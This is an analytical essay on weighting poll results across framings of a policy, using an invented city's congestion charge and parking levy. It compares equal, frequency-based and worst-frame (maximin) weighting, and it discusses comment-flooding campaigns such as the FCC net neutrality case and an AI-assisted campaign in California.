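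Averages may exaggerate how uniform this behaviour is. In *Notes on the Weighting Biases in Value Trees*, Pöyhönen and Hämäläinen (1998) object that earlier studies drew conclusions about individuals from group averages, which tend towards equal weights whatever the individuals do. For example, if three residents each put 80% on a different frame and 10% on each of the other two, every frame averages a third, although nobody chose equal weights. Pöyhönen and two colleagues then tested individuals and found, in *Behavioral and procedural consequences of structural variation in value trees*, that dividing an attribute can raise or lower its weight. The weights therefore still depend on how someone has drawn up the list. A pollster who used a panel would probably average its answers, and the pull towards equal weights would then matter even if it described no single member.

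Pöyhönen (1998), in *On Attribute Weighting in Value Trees*, suggests that the numbers people assign to attributes mostly reflect how they rank them, not how much more they care about one than another. She also reports an experiment in which greater awareness of the method reduced biases in weighting, so training a panel might help.

Probability estimates behave similarly, which matters if the weights are meant to be the probability that each frame is right. In five studies, Fox and Clemen (2005), in *Subjective Probability Assessment in Decision Analysis*, found that people's estimates are biased towards giving every listed event an equal share. The bias was weaker among people who knew more about the subject, but leading experts in decision analysis showed it too. Fox and Clemen think that people start from equal shares and then adjust too little. A resident who believes that cost deserves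 a third of the weight, but sees two cost frames on a list of four, would start by giving those two frames half the weight. If the resident adjusted only halfway towards a third, the cost frames would still get about 42%.

Ding and Feldman (2025) measured a related effect in *Revisiting partition priming in judgement under uncertainty*, a replication of work by Craig Fox and Yuval Rottenstreich with 603 Americans. They varied the wording of questions rather than a list of events. They asked participants how likely it was that the warmest day of the next week would be a weekday. When the wording suggested two cases, weekday or weekend, the average answer was 57%. When it suggested seven, one for each day, the average was 67%. Equal weight on each case would have given 50% and 71%. For a question about whether a job applicant would get an offer, the averages were 60% when the wording suggested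 two cases and 48% when it prompted comparison with all the applicants. Most of the effects were smaller than in the original studies, and the wording made no clear difference to answers about share prices or to whether people chose a hypothetical bet over a certain $10.

The effect may persist when money is at stake. In *How psychological framing affects economic market prices in the lab and field*, Sonnemann, Camerer and colleagues (2013) found signs of it in prediction markets for economic statistics and in horse racing, although they acknowledge that other theories might explain each result taken alone.

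None of these experiments asked people to weight descriptions of a policy, and many of the splitting studies used students and hypothetical decisions. Marttunen and colleagues also examined 61 real environmental and energy decisions and found no evidence that people tend to give every objective the same weight. A panel would therefore probably do better than equal weights when a list contains copies. But it would probably still give cost more weight when the list had more cost wordings, and the pollster could no longer claim that nobody had discretion over the weights.

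### Removing copies from the list

A defender of equal weights can reply that no careful pollster would accept "a new tax on commuters" on a list that already has a cost frame. This reply works in the invented city. The pollster needs to delete one of the two wordings, but it hardly matters which, because keeping the new one instead of the old one gives the charge 51.3% and the levy 47.7%, close to the original result.

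The pollster then needs a reason for calling them the same frame. They raise the same consideration, but the opponent could cite Hardisty, Johnson and Weber's experiment as evidence that the word "tax" changes some people's choices, and argue that the new wording should therefore count as a separate frame. Gustafsson considers a stricter test for states of the world, which treats two states as distinct only if some possible option has different outcomes in them. Applied to frames, with support as the outcome, this test would merge exact duplicates but keep the tax wording separate, because support for the charge differs by two points. Gustafsson himself also expects the test to produce an enormous number of states.

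Decision analysts have the same difficulty with lists of objectives. Marttunen, Haag and colleagues (2019), in *Methods to inform the development of concise objectives hierarchies in multi-criteria decision analysis*, offer methods for shortening these lists, partly to prompt discussion with the people involved about what belongs on them. That seems sensible for a city too, but discussing what belongs on the list means discussing how much each consideration should count.

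The original three frames are open to the same challenge. An opponent of the charge could argue that clean air and shorter journeys are both benefits, and that listing them separately gives benefits two thirds of the weight. If the pollster agrees and merges them into one frame, with support halfway between the two, the charge averages 48.5% and the levy 47.25%, so the charge loses its majority even though nobody has added a duplicate. Sinn's tree gives the same figures if its first fork separates costs from benefits, but gives the charge its original 52% if that fork has three branches. The pollster could also get the same result by keeping the three frames and giving cost half the weight. Critics would probably recognise that as a choice of weights, but they might easily see merging the frames as only an editorial change.

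## Weights from how often a frame occurs in public discourse

With frequency weights, each frame counts in proportion to how often it occurs in public discourse. A pollster gathers news reports, speeches or other texts about the city's two measures, identifies the frame each text uses, and weights each frame by its share of the texts. Suppose 70% of the texts stress cost, 20% clean air and 10% traffic. Average support is then 0.7 × 38 + 0.2 × 62 + 0.1 × 56 = 44.6% for the congestion charge and 46.4% for the parking levy, so the levy leads. With equal weights, the charge led by 52% to 48%.

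### Sampling frames as well as people

The main argument for these weights comes from sampling. Pollsters want their respondents to resemble the population, and the psychologist Egon Brunswik argued in the mid-twentieth century that the situations in which researchers study people should be representative too. In his "representative design", an experimenter draws the conditions of an experiment from the environment to which the results should apply. By the same reasoning, a frame that residents encounter every week should count for more than one they rarely encounter.

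In *Generalizing Survey Experiments Using Topic Sampling*, Scott Clifford, Thomas Leeper and Carlisle Rainey apply a similar idea to the topics of survey experiments. They draw many policies at random from a defined population of policies instead of picking one by hand. They find that telling people where the parties stand has a much larger effect for some policies than for others, so an experiment on a single policy could easily mislead.

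Random sampling needs a population, and Naik and Reck pointed out that frames have no objective one. Frequency weights get around part of this problem because they rely on published texts. There is a definite number of published texts about a congestion charge, even though nobody can list every possible description of it.

Equal weights can also give a lot of influence to a description that almost nobody uses. Suppose 1% of texts call the charge the first step towards banning cars, and only 20% of residents support it under that description. Adding this frame to the original three lowers average support for the charge from 52% to 44% with equal weights, but only from 44.6% to 44.4% with frequency weights.

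### A precedent in welfare economics

Economists have used frequencies in a similar way to judge what is good for someone whose choices are inconsistent. Apesteguia and Ballester (2015), in *A Measure of Rationality and Welfare*, start from a record of the menus a person faced, what the person picked each time, and how often each combination occurred. They look for the ranking of options that fits this record best. For any ranking P, they take each choice and count the options on the menu that P places above the one the person picked. They multiply each count by that choice's share of the record and add up the results:

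swaps(P) = Σ f(A, a) × (number of options in A that P ranks above a)

Here A is a menu, a is the option picked from it, and f(A, a) is the share of recorded choices in which the person faced A and picked a. The ranking with the lowest total is the best available estimate of what the person prefers.

One of Apesteguia and Ballester's examples, with numbers added, shows how this differs from Bernheim and Rangel's unanimity rule. In 45% of the record, a person picks x over y, and in another 45% they pick y over z. In 5% they pick z over x, and in the last 5% they pick y when all three are available. The ranking x, y, z conflicts only with the two rare choices, by one swap each, so its total is 0.10. Every other ranking places y above x or z above y, so its total is at least 0.45. But the unanimity rule ranks z above x, because the person never picks x in the 10% of the record where both are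 available.

Apesteguia and Ballester study menus, but their measure also applies to frames when there are only two options. Suppose each resident had to choose between the charge and the levy. A ranking would add one swap each time somebody chose the option it placed second. The charge would therefore come first if residents chose it more than half the time, with each frame counted as often as it occurred. This is a frequency-weighted average of direct choices, whereas the city's pollsters asked about the charge and the levy separately.

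Apesteguia and Ballester also prove that their method finds the person's true ranking if, for any two options, the person picks the better one more often than the worse one in total across all the menus that contain both. They show that this condition holds in several standard models of error, such as those where random mistakes affect how the person values each option.

This result supports frequency weights less than it seems to. In the models Apesteguia and Ballester check, the person picks the better option at least as often as the worse one in every menu, so the method would find the true ranking whatever the frequencies were. In the city, the frames disagree about which measure is ahead. If one measure really is better, some frames must be misleading people, and the condition holds only if those frames are not too common. A misleading frame that made up 70% of the discourse could easily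 violate that condition. They acknowledge that their result can fail when people overlook good options. Lu and Netzer, who extend the method to consumer purchases, also find that the condition they need holds in some models of behaviour but not in others.

Another difference is that Apesteguia and Ballester have in mind cases where outside circumstances determine how often a person faces each menu, whereas in a political dispute, the people on each side strongly influence how often everyone else encounters each frame.

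### Counting the frames

To calculate frequency weights, somebody must decide which frame each text uses, and researchers often start with human readers. The Media Frames Corpus, which Dallas Card and colleagues released in 2015, contains American newspaper articles on immigration, smoking and same-sex marriage. Readers marked the passages that used any of 15 broad categories of frame, such as economics, morality, or health and safety, and recorded the main frame of each article. Researchers can then train a program, called a classifier, on the hand-labelled articles and use it to label many more.

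A classifier's mistakes affect the average only to the extent that they move weight between frames with different levels of support. If it mistook a quarter of the clean-air texts for cost texts, 5% of the total weight would move from a frame with 62% support for the charge to one with 38%. Average support for the charge would fall by 0.05 × 24 = 1.2 percentage points.

The choice of corpus (the collection of texts) can matter more. Past poll questions are one convenient source. Kaufman (2018), in *An Automated Method to Estimate Survey Question Bias*, studied almost one million of them from the archive of the Roper Center, an American polling library. He trained a model on more than eight million congressional speeches and press releases to identify which words Democrats and Republicans tend to use, then scored the poll questions by their wording. Questions about abortion and immigration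 generally leaned conservative, while those about health care and education consistently leaned liberal.

Kaufman's scores measure which party's language a question resembles, not whether it stresses cost or clean air. In a question about a legal route to citizenship, for instance, "undocumented" counted as Democratic, while "way" and "become" counted as Republican. Still, his results are a reason not to take frequency weights from old polls. Those weights would favour conservative wordings on immigration and liberal ones on health care, and they might reflect other pollsters' habits rather than what the public had heard.

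The result also depends on what the pollster counts. Imagine 100 texts about the city's measures, of which 70 stress cost, 20 clean air and 10 traffic. A motoring group wrote 51 of the cost texts, and everyone else wrote one text each. If the pollster counts authors instead of texts, cost and clean air have 20 each and traffic has 10. Counting readers would change the weights again if, for example, each clean-air text had three times as many readers as any other text.

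| Unit of counting (invented data) | Shares for cost, clean air and traffic (%) | Congestion charge (%) | Parking levy (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Texts | 70, 20, 10 | 44.6 | 46.4 |
| Authors | 40, 40, 20 | 51.2 | 47.8 |
| Readers | 50, 43, 7 | 49.6 | 47.4 |

The levy leads if the pollster counts texts, but the charge leads if the pollster counts authors or readers. The sampling argument supports counting readers, because it is about the frames people meet, so a text that nobody reads should not count. But readership figures are harder to obtain than texts, and a pollster who counts texts instead should say so.

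Pollsters can leave out very rare frames, because a frame with 1% of the weight can move the average by only about one percentage point. This saves money, because telling even five wordings apart can take several thousand respondents, as Kaufman notes.

### Splitting a frame and flooding the discourse

Adding a near-duplicate to the list does little under frequency weights. Suppose the pollster lists "a new tax on commuters" separately from the original cost frame and finds that 30% of all texts use it. The original cost frame keeps the other 40%. Support for the charge is 38% under the original wording and 36% under the new one, so the average is

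0.4 × 38 + 0.3 × 36 + 0.2 × 62 + 0.1 × 56 = 44.0%

The charge loses 0.6 points. The same addition cost it 4 points under equal weights.

The loss is small because frequency weights are additive, so when a pollster splits a frame, the weights of the parts add up to the weight of the whole. If a share v of the weight moves to a wording under which support differs by d points, the average changes by v × d, which here is 0.3 × (−2) = −0.6 points. For an exact duplicate, d is zero and the average doesn't change. Adding more cost wordings also makes little difference. As long as support for the charge under each of them is between 36% and 38%, the average stays between 43.2% and 44.6%, however many there are.

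Merging frames also has little effect under frequency weights. Merging clean air and traffic produces a frame with their total weight of 30%, and support for the charge falls only from 44.6% to 44.3%. Under equal weights, the same merger lowered support by 3.5 points.

Additivity holds only if the pollster counts each text once. If a text that uses both cost wordings counts in full under each, splitting the frame gives cost extra weight again.

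An opponent of the charge can still change the weights by producing more texts. If the number of cost texts doubles and nothing else changes, there are 140 of them for every 20 about clean air and 10 about traffic. The cost frame's weight rises from 70% to 82%, the charge falls to 41.9% and the levy to 45.8%. In general, if a frame has weight w and its volume grows by a factor of r, its new weight is

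rw / (1 − w + rw)

If each frame starts with a third of the texts, the charge loses its majority once the number of cost texts grows to more than 1.5 times its original level, and the levy overtakes the charge at about 2.7 times. Publishing that many texts is more work than adding a question to a list, but the amount of work depends on the subject. The same percentage increase might take thousands of articles in a national debate but only a few dozen in an argument about parking.

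A pollster could limit flooding by weighting each frame by the share of residents who have encountered it at least once. If 95% have encountered the cost frame, 80% the clean-air frame and 60% the traffic frame, these weights give the charge 50.8% and the levy 47.7%. If opponents repeated the cost argument until every resident had encountered it, the charge would still have 50.5%.

But these weights are not additive, because most of the 95% who have met the cost frame have probably met it in more than one wording. If 90% of residents have met the original wording and 90% have met "a new tax on commuters", listing the two separately gives the cost frame 180 units instead of 95. The charge then drops to 46.8%, almost level with the levy at 46.7%. Ignoring repetition therefore limits flooding, but it again makes it worthwhile to pad the list, unless the pollster can say which wordings belong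 together.

### Whether repetition changes opinion

Doubling the number of cost texts changes the weights, but it may not change what residents think. In *Framing Public Opinion in Competitive Democracies* (2007), Dennis Chong and James Druckman reported experiments with adults and students on two issues, the management of urban growth and the right of an extremist group to hold a rally. They varied the strength of the frames, how often people encountered them, and whether people heard one side or both. Framing effects depended more on strength than on repetition. In an older experiment, Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty similarly found that three arguments from a fellow student persuaded students no more than one did.

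If residents react in the same way, doubling how often the cost argument appears would hardly change their support for the charge, yet the frequency-weighted average would fall by 2.7 points. Repetition probably has some effect, since Druckman, Fein and Leeper found that it could give one side an advantage over time. But these experiments don't suggest that a frame's influence grows in proportion to its share of the discourse.

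The average may also be unrepresentative because each respondent answers under one frame, and weighting the answers treats residents as if each had heard only one argument, when they may have heard all three. Residents who find the clean-air argument by far the most convincing might side with it even if it made up only two in ten of the arguments they heard. A plainly worded question to people who have followed the debate would probably measure their present opinion better, although the pollster would still have to choose the wording.

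Repetition affects how common people think an opinion is. Weaver, Garcia and colleagues ran six experiments on this in *Inferring the Popularity of an Opinion From Its Familiarity* (2007). In one, 177 students read remarks from a supposed focus group of five New Jersey homeowners about preserving open land, an issue the researchers had invented. Students who read one favourable remark estimated on average that 57% of the state's homeowners agreed with it. The average estimate was 72% among those who read three favourable remarks by three people, and 66% among those who read the same three remarks by one person.

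In another experiment, 305 students read an e-mail from a member of a fictitious Belgian party who wanted the party to take a more moderate position. Some saw the e-mail three times on the page, as if the software had copied it by accident. On average, they estimated support for this position within the party at 44%, compared with 38% among those who saw it once. The difference remained when Weaver and colleagues looked only at students who correctly reported that the copies were identical and came from one person.

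Weaver and colleagues say that one person repeating an opinion three times had, on average, 90% of the influence of three people. This appears to compare the raw estimates. Students guessed 57% after a single remark, 66% after one person repeated it, and 72% after three people made it, and 66 is about 91% of 72. Measured from the 57% guess, repetition added 9 points and three people added 15, so repetition had about 60% of the effect in that experiment.

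The effect also depends on what people already know. When one member of the fictitious party made three remarks instead of one, the average estimate rose from 43% to 63%. When the speaker was a Republican, and students already had some idea of what Republicans thought, the estimates were 39% after three remarks and 43% after one, not a significant difference. In a further experiment, Princeton students judged opinion on their own campus, and prior knowledge prevented the effect only briefly. Repetition made no clear difference at first, but after the students had spent about five minutes on an unrelated article, it raised their estimate from 3.6 to 4.4 on a seven-point scale.

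A panel's impressions of which arguments are common can be biased, so a pollster should take frequencies from records instead. The same bias could affect officials who judge public opinion by the messages they receive.

### Comments in bulk

Pollsters should be wary of using public comments on proposed American regulations as a corpus, because many of the comments can be fake. In the largest known example, the Federal Communications Commission received more than 22 million comments in 2017 while preparing to repeal its net neutrality rules, which stopped internet providers from slowing or blocking websites or charging companies for faster delivery. The New York Attorney General's office later found that nearly 18 million of the comments were fake, as Arbel (2021) reported for the Associated Press.

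Fake comments came from both sides. The Republic's *NY AG*, also an Associated Press report, says that an industry group called Broadband for America spent $4.2 million, or about 50 cents per comment, on a campaign that generated more than 8.5 million fake comments supporting repeal. The internet providers had hired outside firms to collect comments, and according to Today's General Counsel's *AG Report* (2021), investigators found no evidence that the providers knew directly of the fraud. One college student in California apparently submitted about 7.7 million other fake comments, which opposed repeal, according to The Daily Beast's *The FCC Got 22 Million Comments on Net Neutrality*.

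The totals could reveal little about genuine opinion. If the other 4 million or so comments were genuine and each took a side, the share of all comments supporting repeal could only have ranged from about 39%, if every genuine comment opposed it, to about 57%, if every one supported it. Frequency weights taken from this corpus would mostly have measured how often the campaigns' descriptions of the issue appeared.

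A more recent case is closer to the invented city because it involved a trade-off between air quality and household costs. In June 2025 the board of the South Coast Air Quality Management District in California voted on rules that would have put a fee on gas water heaters and furnaces. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Southern California air board rejected pollution rules after flood of comments* (2026), opponents sent the agency more than 20,000 comments through CiviClick, which sells AI-powered software for advocacy campaigns. The agency's agenda items typically draw only a handful of comments. The board rejected the rules by seven votes to five.

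It is unclear how many of these comments were fake. The agency's staff contacted a small sample of the senders. ZDNet Korea's *AI로 정부 정책에 영향력 행사...美 대기질 규제안 부결* reports that five replied, of whom two confirmed their messages and three knew nothing about them. An opinion article, the Los Angeles Times' *Investigate the AI campaigns flooding public agencies with fake comments* (2026), correctly calls this a majority of respondents, but it is weak evidence that the comments as a whole were fake. CiviClick's chief executive says that the company contacted more than 500,000 residents and sent messages only for those who agreed. If so, about 4% agreed, and the comments came from real people using text that someone else had prepared.

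It is also uncertain what the software contributed and whether the comments changed the outcome. Wilkins notes in *Barrage of Emails From AI Politics Platform Defeats Clean Air Initiative* that nobody has established where the campaign used AI. Insiders at the agency told the Los Angeles Times that the messages almost certainly influenced the board. The consultant who ran the campaign said CiviClick made the difference, but he was speaking in a sponsored interview, and consultants benefit from such claims. One board member who voted no cited the cost of household appliances, a concern she could have had without any e-mails.

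Such software makes duplicates harder to remove from a corpus. Wilkins reports that CiviClick advertises automatically varied messages with unlimited subject lines and texts. A pollster who deleted only identical comments would remove old-fashioned form letters, including those that real people had chosen to sign, but would miss thousands of reworded versions of one argument. Making similar texts share a weight could limit the effect of coordinated copies, if the pollster had a good measure of similarity.

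Marcum and Paine, who both handled public comments as federal officials, point out in *How Many Comments is a Lot?* (2026) that American rulemaking law does not require an agency to consider how many comments it receives, and focuses on the substance of the distinct arguments. They think totals can roughly indicate support or opposition, but that large totals can hide the few comments with useful information. An agency that reads for arguments gains nothing from repeated copies of the same one. It can ignore the copies because it is looking for reasons to change a rule, whereas a pollster who wants an average still has to give each argument a weight.

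Even without fraud, comments sent to an agency would be a poor source of frequency weights. Most residents never read them, so the 20,000 messages in California changed the frames officials encountered far more than those the public encountered. A television campaign against the rules, by contrast, would have changed the frames residents encountered.

### Money and access

That television campaign illustrates the main objection to frequency weights. How often people meet a frame depends partly on who can afford advertising, employ a press office or get quoted in the news. If a motoring group pays for most of the cost texts, it may persuade some residents directly, and under frequency weights it also increases the weight of the frame in which the charge has the least support.

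A supporter of frequency weights can reply that equal weights don't reflect how people encounter the issue. Equal weights give an argument that appears throughout the newspapers the same influence as one that a pollster found in a single leaflet. They also give power to whoever writes the list of frames, and that person may be no more representative of the public than a newspaper owner is.

These answer different questions. The council may want to know how residents respond to the descriptions now in circulation. In that case, the influence of money is part of what the pollster is measuring, and removing it would make the answer less accurate. Or the council may want to know which measure deserves to win. On Naik and Reck's probability reading, a frame's weight is the chance that it reveals what people really want, and an advertising budget is no evidence of that.

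Frequency could be weak evidence if many people had independently decided that cost was the main issue. Twenty residents' associations that reach the same view separately are stronger evidence than twenty leaflets from one lobby. This is a reason to count authors instead of texts when the average is meant to guide policy, although authors may copy one another, and one campaign can publish under many names.

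Equal weights don't follow from the objection either. Money may have made the cost frame more common than it would otherwise be, but that doesn't show that its proper share is a third. It might still be the most common frame if nobody could buy attention.

Using the average to make decisions would also give people a new reason to flood public discourse with their preferred frame. The pollster can reduce this risk by taking the frequencies from a period before anyone knew about the poll, and can publish how large a change in the number of texts would reverse the result. In the city, 75% more clean-air texts would tie the charge with the levy. That is 150 more texts in a corpus of 1,000, which a determined campaign could probably produce in a few weeks.

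## Judging a policy by its worst frame

The worst-frame rule scores each policy by its lowest support in any frame and ranks the policies by those scores. It has no weights for a campaign to change, whereas a campaign can change frequency weights by publishing more texts and equal weights by getting another question onto the list. In the invented city, the congestion charge scores 38 and the parking levy 45, both in the cost frame, so the levy ranks first even though the charge leads by 12 points in the clean-air frame and 7 points in the traffic frame.

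The score is the minimum support the levy should get: at least 45% should back it, whichever frame on the list people hear. A council facing a referendum may care more about this minimum than about any average if it doesn't know how the ballot paper will describe the levy. Using the rule this way doesn't require believing that one frame is the right one, so someone who shares Bernheim's doubts can still use it.

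Decision theorists call the general version maximin, and they usually defend it as a cautious response to missing probabilities. The statistician Abraham Wald recommended it in 1950 for problems in which the experimenter has no probabilities for the possible states of the world, or doesn't know them.

### Allowing more than one weighting

*Maxmin Expected Utility with a Non-Unique Prior* (Gilboa and Schmeidler, 1986) begins with a puzzle from Daniel Ellsberg that resembles Raiffa's urn game. Urn A holds 50 black balls and 50 red ones, while urn B holds 100 black and red balls in unknown proportions. People typically don't mind which colour they bet on, but they would rather bet on urn A. No single probability can explain this, because if black and red are equally likely in urn B, a bet on it should be worth as much as a bet on urn A.

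Gilboa and Schmeidler suggest that the player knows too little to settle on one probability and so considers several. Suppose the player thinks that between 40 and 60 of the balls in urn B are black. A cautious player judges each bet by its worst case, which is a 40% chance of winning on either black or red. Both are worse than the 50% chance urn A offers.

This changes the lesson of Raiffa's coin, which Sinn used to defend equal probabilities. A cautious player would value the game more if a coin chose the colour, because the lowest possible chance of winning would rise from 40% to 50%. The coin is a hedge because a bet on black and a bet on red do badly in different circumstances.

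Gilboa and Schmeidler prove that this attitude follows from six conditions. Four are routine: the person ranks all the options consistently, tiny changes don't cause jumps in the ranking, an option that is at least as good in every state is at least as good overall, and the person is not indifferent between all the options. The other two replace the independence condition that Sinn uses to justify averages, as do Naik and Reck.

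One is uncertainty aversion, which says that if two options are equally good, a mixture of them must be at least as good as either. Suppose another measure has the charge's figures for cost and clean air swapped, with 62% support in the cost frame, 38% in the clean-air frame and 56% in the traffic frame. It ties with the charge under the worst-frame rule, at 38. A coin toss between the two has expected support of 50%, 50% and 56%, so it scores 50. Full independence forbids this improvement, because it requires two tied options to stay tied when we mix each of them with the same third option, whatever that option is.

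The other condition, certainty-independence, keeps that requirement only when the third option is equally good in every state. Mixing either the charge or its mirror image half and half with a measure that has 50% support in every frame raises its score from 38 to 44, so the two stay tied. A constant option can't serve as a hedge because it does equally well in every frame. Gilboa and Schmeidler also think people find mixtures with a constant easier to picture, and so are less likely to reverse their preferences over them.

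A person who meets all six conditions acts as if they had a set of probability distributions in mind and judged each option by its lowest expected utility over that set. Naik and Reck adapt this to frames. Their planner now finds several weightings of the frames acceptable instead of one. Proposition 3 says that the planner then scores each option by its lowest weighted average. With support in place of utility, this becomes

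score(x) = min Σ w_f × s_f(x)

where the minimum runs over every admissible weighting. It is as if an opponent could choose the weights after seeing the policy, but only from an agreed set.

If the set contains a single weighting, the score is the ordinary cross-frame average. If it contains every weighting, the opponent puts all the weight on the frame in which the policy does worst, and no average can be lower. The worst-frame rule is therefore the most cautious member of a family of rules. The six conditions justify the family, but a pollster needs a further reason to accept every weighting.

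Naik and Reck's version of uncertainty aversion concerns mixtures of two weightings of a single option, whereas Gilboa and Schmeidler's concerns mixtures of two options. A planner hedges by combining options that do badly in different frames, and the proof of Proposition 3 relies on Gilboa and Schmeidler's theorem, so the proposition seems to need their condition rather than Naik and Reck's.

### How much doubt reverses the ranking

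As a compromise between the average and the worst frame, a pollster can start with equal weights and let each one move by up to some amount d, as long as they still add up to one. For the charge, the least favourable choice moves d of the weight from the clean air frame, where support is 62%, to the cost frame, where it is 38%. This lowers the average by 24d, to 52 − 24d. The same shift is the least favourable one for the levy, but it lowers the levy's average by only 5d, to 48 − 5d, because support for the levy hardly varies between frames.

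The two are equal when 52 − 24d = 48 − 5d, which gives d = 4/19, or about 0.21. At that point the cost frame has 54% of the weight, traffic 33% and clean air 12%.

| Largest shift from equal weights (d) | Congestion charge | Parking levy |
|---|---|---|
| 0 (equal weights) | 52 | 48 |
| 0.10 | 49.6 | 47.5 |
| 0.21 | 47.0 | 47.0 |
| 0.33 | 44 | 46.3 |
| 0.67 (every weighting allowed) | 38 | 45 |

(Beyond one third, the clean-air frame has no weight left to give, so the extra weight on cost comes from traffic and the two formulas change slightly.)

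The charge's majority is much less secure than its lead. It disappears once d exceeds 0.083, when the cost frame can have about 42% of the weight instead of a third. A pollster who reported only that the charge won by 52% to 48% would omit this.

When d is below 0.21, the charge leads under every admissible weighting, so the lowest-average rule picks it too. Above 0.21, some weightings favour the levy. A council that required all the weightings to agree could not then choose between the two policies, while the lowest-average rule picks the levy. At d = 0.25 it does so even though most of the admissible weightings still favour the charge. Someone who thinks those weightings are equally plausible could reasonably find this too pessimistic.

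Naik and Reck find a similar threshold for default options, such as the contribution rate that a pension plan assigns to people who make no choice. People may stick with a default because opting out is a real burden, or because of a bias that has no bearing on their welfare. A planner who is nearly sure it is a bias may want an extreme default, since almost everyone will reject it and choose for themselves. But if opting out is a real burden, this policy imposes it on nearly everybody. As the planner admits a wider range of weights on the two views, the extreme default stays best until that range passes a threshold. After that, the best default is the one closest to what people would be expected to choose if opting out were no burden.

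Naik and Reck suggest a neighbourhood of this kind for planners who have an estimate of the weights but don't fully trust the model behind it. If the disagreement is philosophical, they suggest listing the relevant frames and allowing every weighting of them. The city's dispute seems closer to the philosophical case. The figure of one third didn't come from a statistical model, so it is hard to say why 0.1 would be a better allowance for error than 0.3.

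A planner who does know the weights can also end up near the worst-frame rule. Naik and Reck consider a planner who replaces each frame's welfare figure v with v^(1−η)/(1−η) before averaging, where a higher η means a stronger dislike of disagreement between frames. If we apply this to the city's support figures with equal weights, the levy overtakes the charge when η is between 3 and 4. As η grows without limit, the ranking approaches that of the worst-frame rule.

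### Copies and sampling error

An exact duplicate of the cost frame does not change the worst-frame scores, because the lowest of 38, 62, 56 and 38 is still 38. Near-copies change them only slightly. Adding "a new tax on commuters" and "one more bill for getting to work" lowers the charge from 38 to 36 and the levy from 45 to 44. In general, if support for every policy under a new wording is within 2 points of its support under the old one, no score can fall by more than 2 points, however many such wordings are added. Under equal weights, the same two additions lower the charge's score by more than 6 points, and it loses its lead.

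The compromise with limited shifts loses most of this protection. If the cost frame is duplicated exactly once, equal weighting gives each of the four frames a quarter of the weight, so the two cost wordings start with half. If each weight can move by up to d, the charge scores 48.5 − 42d and the levy scores 47.25 − 9d. The levy now overtakes the charge at d = 0.04 instead of 0.21. To prevent this, the pollster would have to recognise the two wordings as copies and limit their combined weight.

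Sampling error creates a different problem. Suppose ten wordings of the cost frame all have true support of 38% for the charge, and the pollster puts each to a separate random group of 1,000 people. The ten results will differ by chance, and the rule picks the lowest. The standard error of each result, which measures its typical distance from the truth, is

√(0.38 × 0.62 / 1,000) = 0.0153, or 1.53 percentage points

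The results are approximately normal, and the lowest of ten independent draws from such a distribution is on average 1.54 standard errors below the mean. The expected shortfall is 1.54 × 1.53, or about 2.4 points, so the charge would score about 35.6 even though every wording has the same true support.

The drift grows slowly with the number of copies, from about 0.9 points with two wordings to 3.9 points with a hundred. Smaller samples make it much larger. If the pollster divided 1,000 people among the ten wordings, 100 for each, the expected drift would be about 7.5 points.

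This hardly affects the comparison with the levy, because the levy also does worst in the cost frame and its score would fall by a similar amount. It matters more when policies do worst in different frames. For example, a subsidy for electric cars might have 37% support in the traffic frame and well over half in the others. The charge, with 38% in its worst frame, should rank just above it. With 1,000 people per question, sampling error would put the charge below the subsidy in roughly three polls out of ten if the polls used one cost wording, and in nearly eight out of ten if they used ten.

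Larger samples reduce the drift, but only in inverse proportion to the square root of the sample size, so halving it takes four times as many respondents. Pooling the ten wordings into one result from 10,000 people would remove it, but the pollster would again have to decide which wordings belong together.

### One hostile frame

Under this rule, a single new frame can lower a policy's score but never raise it. Adding the frame that describes the charge as the first step towards banning cars, under which it had 20% support, lowers its score from 38 to 20. Supporters of the charge can't raise its score again by adding favourable frames, as they could with equal weights. They can only look for a description that makes the levy just as unpopular.

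Puppe and Schlag (2006), in *Choice under Complete Uncertainty when Outcome Spaces are State Dependent*, examine how far the usual axioms require maximin, which judges an act by its worst payoff. In their example, one act pays 0 in the first state and 20 in the second, while another pays 1 and 10. Under maximin, the second act is better, even though it pays only 1 more in the first state and 10 less in the second. If payoffs in the first state can only be 0 or 1, and those in the second are always at least 10, the first state decides every comparison under maximin. Puppe and Schlag show that the axioms are equally consistent with ignoring the first state and looking only at the second. But once the possible payoffs in different states overlap, the axioms and certainty-independence together single out maximin.

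That exception is unlikely to help a pollster. Support can in principle be anywhere from 0 to 100% in any frame, and some policy, perhaps a promise never to ban cars, might be popular even in an unfavorable frame.

The better reply is to control which frames are included. Naik and Reck allow a smaller list of relevant frames, which could exclude the car-ban description because the measure doesn't ban cars. Excluding false descriptions is reasonable, but excluding accurate ones as unfair gives whoever approves the list even more power than under equal weights, since any frame on it can lower a policy's score by itself.

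Capping a frame's weight is less severe than judging a policy by its worst frame alone. If the car-ban frame can have at most 5% of the weight and the other weights are free, the charge scores 0.05 × 20 + 0.95 × 38 = 37.1. But ten copies of that frame, each with its own 5% cap, could have half the weight, which would lower the score to 29, so the cap has to apply to their combined weight.

### Gains that don't count

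The rule also gives no credit for higher support outside the worst frame. If the city improved its bus service and support for the charge in the clean-air frame rose from 62% to 90%, the charge's score would still be 38. A measure with 39% support in every frame would rank above one with 38%, 90% and 90%.

This suits a council that wants a guarantee, because higher support in the clean-air frame doesn't help if the campaign turns out to be about cost. It is harder to accept if the score is meant to reflect how much the public supports a policy. Limiting how far the weights can shift deals with the extreme case. With d at 0.1, the measure with two scores of 90 gets 67.5, far above 39.

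Naik and Reck point out that the same rule follows from an analogue of the philosopher John Rawls's difference principle, which judges a society by the position of its worst-off members. Part of the appeal of Rawls's principle is that a gain to one person doesn't compensate somebody else for a loss. This reason doesn't apply to frames, because any resident of the city could have answered under any of them, and nobody is worse off merely because a frame has low support. The case for the worst-frame rule therefore has to rest on uncertainty, not on fairness to frames.

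The lexicographic version of maximin, which Maskin (1979) also analyses in *Decision-Making under Ignorance with Implications for Social Choice*, breaks ties in the lowest score by comparing the second-lowest scores, then the third-lowest, and so on. This rewards gains in other frames when the lowest scores are equal, but it makes exact duplicates matter again. Suppose one policy has 38% support in the cost frame and 62% in the clean-air frame, while another has 55% and 38%. Their lowest scores tie, so the first policy wins on the second-lowest, by 62 to 55. If we add an exact copy of the cost frame, the first policy's scores become 38, 38 and 62, the second's become 38, 55 and 55, and the second policy wins by 55 to 38.

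### Comparing levels across frames

To find the worst frame, a pollster has to compare levels of support between frames, which an average doesn't require. Suppose the question in the cost frame uses the word "accept" where the other two use "support", and this raises agreement with both measures by 15 points. In the cost frame, the charge now has 53% and the levy 60%. The cost frame is still the charge's worst, but the levy's worst is now the traffic frame, at 49%. The charge therefore wins under the worst-frame rule, although the levy still leads by 7 points in the cost frame. With equal weights, both averages rise by 5 points and the gap between them stays the same.

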